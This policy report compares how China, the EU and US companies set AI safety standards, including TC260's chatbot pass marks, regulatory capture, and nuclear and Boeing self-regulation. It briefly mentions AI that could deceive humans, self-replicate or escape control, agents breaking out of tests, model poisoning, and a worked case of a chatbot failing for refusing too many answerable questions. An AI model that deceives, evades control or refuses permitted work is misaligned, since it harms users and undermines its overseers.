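Britain has a well-funded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no statute requiring anyone to write binding standards for frontier models. A government white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, which would apply five broad principles in their own fields. That works tolerably for medical software, which already has a regulator, but less well for general-purpose models, which have none. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That promise was still unfulfilled in November 2026, when the House of Commons business committee addressed the country's approach in *Guardrails for growth*. If Parliament legislates, the institute would be the obvious body to draft the tests, since its staff already run them.

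## How did China write its standards for generative AI?

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Within seven months, a committee under the country's internet regulator had set numerical pass marks for chatbots. The tests check for forbidden content and cover almost none of the dangers that prompted the American proposals of 2023.

### The regulator and its committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules in April 2023. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the CAC and six other central government regulators issued the final version on 10 July. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination,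 respect privacy and intellectual property, and make answers more accurate. They contain no sample sizes or pass marks.

Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Companies normally wait for registration before launching, so it works much like a licence. Officials can also inspect a provider, question it about its training data, and suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

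TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical detail. It formally belongs to China's standards administration, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as an organisation under the CAC. The CAC, which handles registrations, therefore also directs the committee that writes the test. Unlike an American agency, it doesn't have to adopt an outsider's document through a separate rulemaking.

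Companies take a large part in the drafting. The 2025 national standard lists 41 drafting organisations, 23 of them companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The others are universities, state laboratories and government bodies, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no foreign AI developer and no consumer group. The list doesn't show who had the most influence, but the companies were working for a regulator that could keep their products off the market.

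### From draft to national standard

TC260 published a draft for comment on 11 October 2023. The final text, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is dated 29 February 2024 and is usually called TC260-003. Under it, companies are to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they register.

TC260-003 was only a "technical document", which ranks below a national standard. This let the regulator use it while the committee worked on a more formal version, which it published in draft in May 2024. The authorities issued the finished standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The process took about 28 months from the Interim Measures, about a year less than the EU needed for its first harmonised AI standard, and companies had a usable text for most of that time.

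TC260-003 takes its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from earlier rules on online content, which list 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types. Chinese internet companies had been removing such material with keyword lists and human reviewers, so the committee was largely writing down methods the companies already used.

Some requirements became easier to meet over time. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) said that a model's output "shall not contain erroneous content", a requirement no chatbot could have met. The final document asks companies to use technical measures to reduce errors. TC260-003 also required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose a registered one, but the 2025 standard omits this rule. The documents give no reasons for these changes, so it is hard to tell whether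 they resulted from lobbying or ordinary correction.

GB/T 45654-2025 is officially a recommended standard, and its force comes from the registration system it supports. TC260-003 let a company use a different measure if it could prove the measure was equally safe. This resembles the EU's approach to harmonised standards, although a Chinese company has to convince a regulator with much more discretion.

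### What the standard counts

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the full text of the national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

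The main numbers are as follows:

| What the company checks | Minimum size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
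| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly updates |
| Bank of test questions | 2,000 questions | Covers all 31 risks, with monthly updates |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from the bank | At least 90% acceptable, both to people and to software |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

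Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the standard's main requirements. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods, whereas the sampling and refusal rates were compulsory in TC260-003's assessment. The pass marks did not change between February 2024 and November 2025, although the models improved greatly.

### An assessment, step by step

Suppose a company that wants to launch a Chinese-language text chatbot is considering a web forum as a source of training data. It samples 1,000 posts and finds that 62 of them (6.2%) contain listed content, so it can't use the forum.

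Reviewers then read 4,000 items from the rest of the training data and reject 130. The standard allows up to 160, so the data pass this check. Software checks a tenth of all the data and finds 98.6% of that sample acceptable, which is also enough to pass.

Next the company asks the model 1,000 questions from its test bank. Reviewers find 83 unacceptable answers, so the model scores 91.7%, and a software check gives a similar result. The model also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, three more than required.

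Finally, the company asks the model 300 questions that it should answer. The model refuses 21 of them (7%), which is over the limit of 15. It fails because it is too cautious, so the company has to adjust it and test it again.

The questions in this last test must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model can't pass by declining to discuss anything sensitive.

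A company may hire an outside assessor or do the whole safety assessment itself. Under TC260-003, an in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. One person can sign in two of these roles, but a false report can still be traced to a named person.

### Why China could set pass marks

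A reviewer can tell whether an answer insults an ethnic group by reading it. The government wants to prevent the insult itself, so nobody has to find out what a user could do with the answer, as they would when testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

Counting answers also takes little work, and large samples make the results fairly stable. If 88% of a model's answers to a large question bank were acceptable, it would pass a random 1,000-question test by luck only about 3% of the time. The early trials of whether models help people with weapons were far too small to give such stable results.

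The pass mark is still a political choice. Neither document explains why 90% is enough, and it would be a poor limit for questions about weapons, where a single detailed answer could be enough to cause harm. An overall average can also hide a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions might include only 50 on promoting terrorism, which would put about 25 in the sample. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points.

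The refusal test would be easier to adapt. A regulator could replace the political questions with requests for help with pathogens and raise the required refusal rate, though the test would measure only the model's safeguards.

The company also writes its own questions. The standard sets their number and subjects but not their difficulty, so a company could pass by writing questions that any model would handle well. But monthly updates let the company adapt the questions to new models and new ways to trick them without any change to the standard.

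### Narrow scope and little outside scrutiny

Chinese developers that serve the public must register, whereas Meta could opt out of the EU's code. But the Interim Measures exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a model that is very good at hacking and use it internally without registering. The OpenAI and Anthropic accidents of summer 2026 happened before release, so this system would probably not have covered them.

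The tests are also heavily political. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for censorship as well as for accidents. CSET's translation note says that the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) mainly targets content the Communist Party finds objectionable. That includes criticism of its monopoly on power, but also bullying and defamation. A democratic government could borrow the sampling method but would need a very different list of content to test for. A single score for all these subjects is also hard to interpret, since a model that gets 92% might be failing on privacy or on party history.

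Outsiders can read the standard, and TC260 invited comments on the drafts. But the standard does not require companies to publish their test questions, scores or assessment reports, and inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. Independent researchers therefore have little way of knowing whether companies report their scores honestly. NIST publishes its face recognition results, which makes them much easier to trust.

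CSET thinks it is also unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release models quickly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. If so, the standards probably influence what companies test, but dangers the standards omit may get little attention.

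### Deception, self-replication and weapons

TC260-003 does mention the dangers raised in the 2023 proposals. One sentence tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". It also tells them to focus on the risk that people use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The sentence has no test or threshold. It is in the document's fourth chapter, and the compulsory assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so a company could register a service without reporting anything about these risks. The October 2023 draft had no such sentence, and neither the 2024 draft of the national standard nor the final version kept it. TC260 gave no reason for dropping it, though the obvious explanation is that a national standard needs requirements an assessor can check.

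The subject moved to a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024 and revised a year later. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They found that the second version covers nearly 30 risks and treats catastrophic ones in more depth. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. It also suggests guarding against loss of control with "circuit breakers", which would let people shut a system down in an emergency.

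The framework does not specify how much dangerous knowledge is too much or when someone should use the circuit breaker. It does grade risk, however. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading into a formal standard.

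Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. What followed the first framework partly supports this prediction. Four months after releasing it, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Labels are easy to check, however, and Sheehan and Singer also note that China's testing of frontier risks lags behind America's.

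Priorities may have mattered as much as science. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. (Concordia is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety.)

### TC260's work in 2026

TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, which first met on 31 March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said at the meeting that the group should anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Mutual recognition could eventually spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market.

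The official priorities that followed in April were more ordinary:

- grading the risks of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- chatbots that imitate people;
- AI agents;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Agents are the closest of these to frontier safety. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of which would come in the next one to two years. The report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on how independently agents can act and ways for people to intervene. Standards on those points could be somewhat relevant to agents that break out of a test.

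More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended WG9's May meeting and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Europe's JTC 21 is a similar size and became very slow, but WG9 has the backing of a regulator that can settle arguments. WG9 met again in July, and a report on the Chinese news site Sina said standards in six areas would soon go out for public comment.

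Official concern about extreme risks grew in the autumn. The September issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, and that TC260 had released a third version of its framework. But by late November, TC260 had apparently not published a standard that limits a model's dangerous capabilities. State direction helped the committee finish quickly where the test was easy to define, but it could not do the same for dangerous capabilities because nobody had a test for them.

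Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reported on 24 November that China and several other countries had also drafted an international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI. The state news agency said the draft addresses deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, in which someone tampers with a model's training. The draft's title follows the pattern of ISO and IEC's AI standards, which suggests that the standard will go through those bodies.

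## Would standards drafted by companies be strict enough?

Companies have sometimes written strict rules for themselves, mostly when someone else could check on and punish them. Chinese companies helped write the tests for their own chatbots, but under a powerful regulator. American developers would have more freedom under several of the plans in Washington.

### Why a company might aim low

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies for it, and that these companies "are not disinterested".

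Suppose a stricter test for help with biological weapons would delay a developer's new model by a month and cost it $100 million in profit (all figures are invented). The test would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, which is worth $1 billion to society on average. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $50 billion, its expected saving is only $50 million, half the cost of the delay, so a company that followed its financial interest would draft the weaker test.

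A company drafting a standard could make it easy for itself to meet by writing down what it already does and calling that best practice, or by using words such as "appropriate", which are too vague for an auditor to show a violation. It could also draft a rule whose cost would mainly hurt smaller rivals, such as a requirement to have a large compliance department.

The risk of letting companies draft standards is what social scientists call regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under that definition, companies can take a large part in the drafting without causing regulatory capture, as long as the standards serve the public.

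There are also reasonable arguments for letting companies draft the standards. Outsiders sometimes set requirements that nobody can meet, as the Chinese committee did when its first draft banned "erroneous content" from chatbot output. Government drafters also face pressure from interest groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture by AI companies is far from the only danger with a central regulator, because AI threatens the interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

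Companies that share a reputation may want strict rules. Suppose there are six developers like the one above, and a disaster at any of them would lead the government to close all six. A strict test for all six would protect each company from its rivals' mistakes as well as its own. Each company's expected saving would rise from $50 million to $300 million, three times the cost of the delay, so all six should vote for the test.

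However, each company would do even better if it alone skipped the test, which would save it $100 million and add only $50 million to its expected losses. A shared reputation may therefore be enough to get companies to write a strict standard, but not to follow it.

### How well did companies keep their earlier promises?

Two studies scored AI companies, one against the British list of October 2023 and the other against the White House commitments of that July. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared six companies' written policies with the 42 practices on the British list. In this review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, fifteen researchers gave each policy two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might have met and none for a practice it failed to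 meet. At least two people checked each score. The review did not assess what the companies did in practice.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and searched for public evidence that 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

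Both studies covered these six companies:

| Company | Written policy against the British list, 2023 | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80.0% |
| Google (DeepMind in the first study) | 75% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83.3% |
| Amazon | 58% | 66.7% |
| Meta | 48% | 66.7% |

The companies with better written policies mostly showed more evidence of keeping their promises, which is mildly encouraging. These six companies are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74.4% in the second study, against 40.7% for the other ten. The Forum deserves little credit for this, because its members are among the richest developers and all six accepted the commitments in the first round, in July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments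 better. If so, the scores support the complaint that companies agree to do what they already do.

The individual scores support the same conclusion. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores it lists fit 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for all the risks the commitments name.

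The study counted only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise but had good reasons not to disclose its security measures. Outsiders can't tell whether such a company was being secretive or negligent, and the commitments gave nobody the right to check.

The study also gives a rough measure of how vague the wording was. Two of its authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, while two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements arose largely because the text was ambiguous. Professional auditors might do better, but they would be working from the same text. The British list had a similar problem. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the practice might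 be too broad.

Company drafting worked fairly well in one area. The eight companies whose models produce images or audio averaged 83.9% on the commitment to label such content or make it traceable, the highest average for any commitment. Many of them follow Content Credentials, a technical standard from an industry coalition, and six sit on the coalition's steering committee. The standard is specific, and outsiders can see whether a company uses it. Labelling an image also doesn't delay a product launch, so this success may not carry over to tests for dangerous capabilities.

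The British list shows that a government can ask for more than most companies are doing. In October 2023, five of the six companies had not yet published a policy linking capabilities to safeguards. But even companies that met every request would have left gaps. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), MIRI, an AI safety research institute, considered most of the British requests fine but also listed priorities that company policies did not address at all.

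More recent evidence is less favourable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July on grades published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the industry's weakest area was its plans for preventing existential catastrophe. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

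### Who sits on the drafting committees?

JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, mainly through LinkedIn, who said they were involved or whom others described as involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The count missed anyone whose involvement wasn't mentioned online, and the European Commission put the membership at more than 200.

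The European Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part in the committee's work. In its written answers for that investigation, it acknowledged that industry still supplied the majority of participants. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 survey of the committee's working groups. Both accounts could be roughly right if many consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are on a closed platform that identifies experts only by the national body that appointed them.

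Headcounts may not matter much. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, so its staff may sit on several delegations. Another expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

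Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the group that collected it campaigns against corporate lobbying. In its reply, the Commission pointed out that an association of small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and that a consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, had an editor from Microsoft who also edited the European standard on the same subject for JTC 21, the European standards committee. An expert who sat on both committees said that large American companies pushed hard for Europe to use the international text. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own standard. The companies lost because an outside body could refuse their preferred text, but the dispute delayed the start of work on the European standard by more than a year.

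The Commission can also restrict or withdraw its citation of a standard if a national government or the European Parliament formally objects. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the law professor Karen Yeung urges the Commission to go further and use the delay to issue its own specifications through a more open process.

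Corporate Europe Observatory asked for conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied, probably correctly, that such rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), calls for more openness instead.

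The best study of industry influence in the United States covers AI policy in general. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Experts in 15 of the interviews said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, for example by publishing their own safety policies as a model for regulation. Experts in 13 mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying.

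Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although that is the form of capture people mention most in public debate. A former congressional staffer combined the two concerns, suggesting that large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices, which would save them new expense and force rivals to match them.

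Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Seventeen interviews can't show how often lobbying changed a rule, and they took place before the states passed their frontier AI laws. Still, those laws require developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which looks a lot like what the staffer described.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

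The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at their plants. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit and grade each plant.

Nuclear companies help write INPO's rules. For example, an industry advisory group and INPO staff together produced *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. But according to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, the industry takes part in developing standards and INPO decides. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

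INPO's reports are confidential, but a bad grade can affect what a utility pays for insurance. If problems continue, INPO can take them to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. Slides from a talk at Stanford's CISAC also credit INPO's independence from its members and its exclusive focus on nuclear safety. These accounts are favorable to INPO, but they agree on how the system works.

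The utilities accepted all this for much the same reason as the six imaginary developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the industry recognised that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". The main book on the subject, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

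Since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, no American nuclear plant has had one as serious. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, points out that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry did not create it to replace the regulator. The commission still licensed and inspected plants, set binding standards and fined companies.

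INPO sometimes needed that help. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the commission shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Even together, the two bodies missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

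The offshore oil industry shows how a copy of INPO can go wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for drilling companies in 2011, in addition to strong federal regulation, as Claims Journal (2010) had reported it might. The commission found that safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", and that the federal regulator had based its own rules on them. The institute is also the industry's main lobby, so the commission wanted the new safety body to be separate from it, but the industry put its new safety centre inside the institute.

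Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers and could often pass the cost of safety on to them. AI companies compete fiercely, and one of them can lose its lead by delaying a month. Competition may now be testing INPO as well. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* quotes a consultant who says that the institute's oversight goes well beyond the regulator's. But several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining, according to an excerpt published by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

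### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's experience shows the risk of letting companies check their own compliance, more than the risk of letting them write the standards. The FAA wrote the safety rules for airliners but lacked the staff to check every part of a new design, so it authorised some Boeing employees to decide on its behalf whether the company's aircraft met the rules. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79.

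The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn this until after the first crash. The company also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

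The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had the technical knowledge to find the fault, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, and 39% of the employees who answered an internal survey in 2016 said they had perceived undue pressure.

The people who inspected nuclear plants for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked for INPO or for another utility, which would suffer if the plant had an accident. Boeing employed the people who inspected its aircraft, and it would suffer if an aircraft was late. INPO's inspections were also in addition to the regulator's, while the FAA's programme let the company do some of the regulator's work.

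An AI developer is in a position more like Boeing's if it writes its own test for biological weapons risks, runs the test and decides whether the result is acceptable. Unlike Boeing, it can also set the limit it has to meet.

Boeing did not settle the criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA until January 2021, when it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A month earlier, Congress had passed a law that required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and restricted what it could delegate.

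### What the stricter systems had in common

Three conditions recur in these cases: someone outside the industry can reject a weak text, inspectors have access, and breaking the rules is expensive.

| Case | Could outsiders reject the text? | Could outsiders inspect? | Was there a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Only before the companies signed | Only if a company agreed | None in the text |
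| JTC 21's standards | Yes, the Commission can refuse them | In part; most high-risk systems need only a self-assessment | Fines for breaking the AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Nuclear plants | The regulator had its own binding rules | Yes, both INPO and the regulator | Fines, shutdowns and higher insurance costs |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA wrote the rules | Yes, but the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff | Yes, but mostly after the crashes |

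FINRA and NERC, which write rules for securities firms and electricity companies, meet all three conditions because federal agencies supervise them. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no agency to reject its drafts, and nobody has announced what penalties it could impose.

The Boeing case shows that a regulator needs technical staff as well as formal powers. The FAA could have kept more of the work for itself and demanded more information, but it needed enough engineers to know what to ask. An AI regulator would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

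Many campaigners don't want companies to write the standards at all. On 16 September 2026, a day after OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a joint standards body, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further.

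The letter cites that summer's accidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. It also says experience has proven "time and again" that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules. That is too sweeping, since companies did reasonably well on labelling AI-generated content. But INPO's record gives the letter's opponents little support, because a government regulator with binding rules backed the institute throughout.

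The demand that states stay free to set their own standards is useful because California or New York could require a stronger standard even if the companies persuaded a federal agency to adopt a weak one. The drawback is that developers might have to satisfy several sets of rules.

The letter doesn't say which agency should set the standards or who should draft them. An agency short of specialists could meet the letter's main demand by adopting the companies' draft, much as the offshore drilling regulator did with the petroleum institute's standards.
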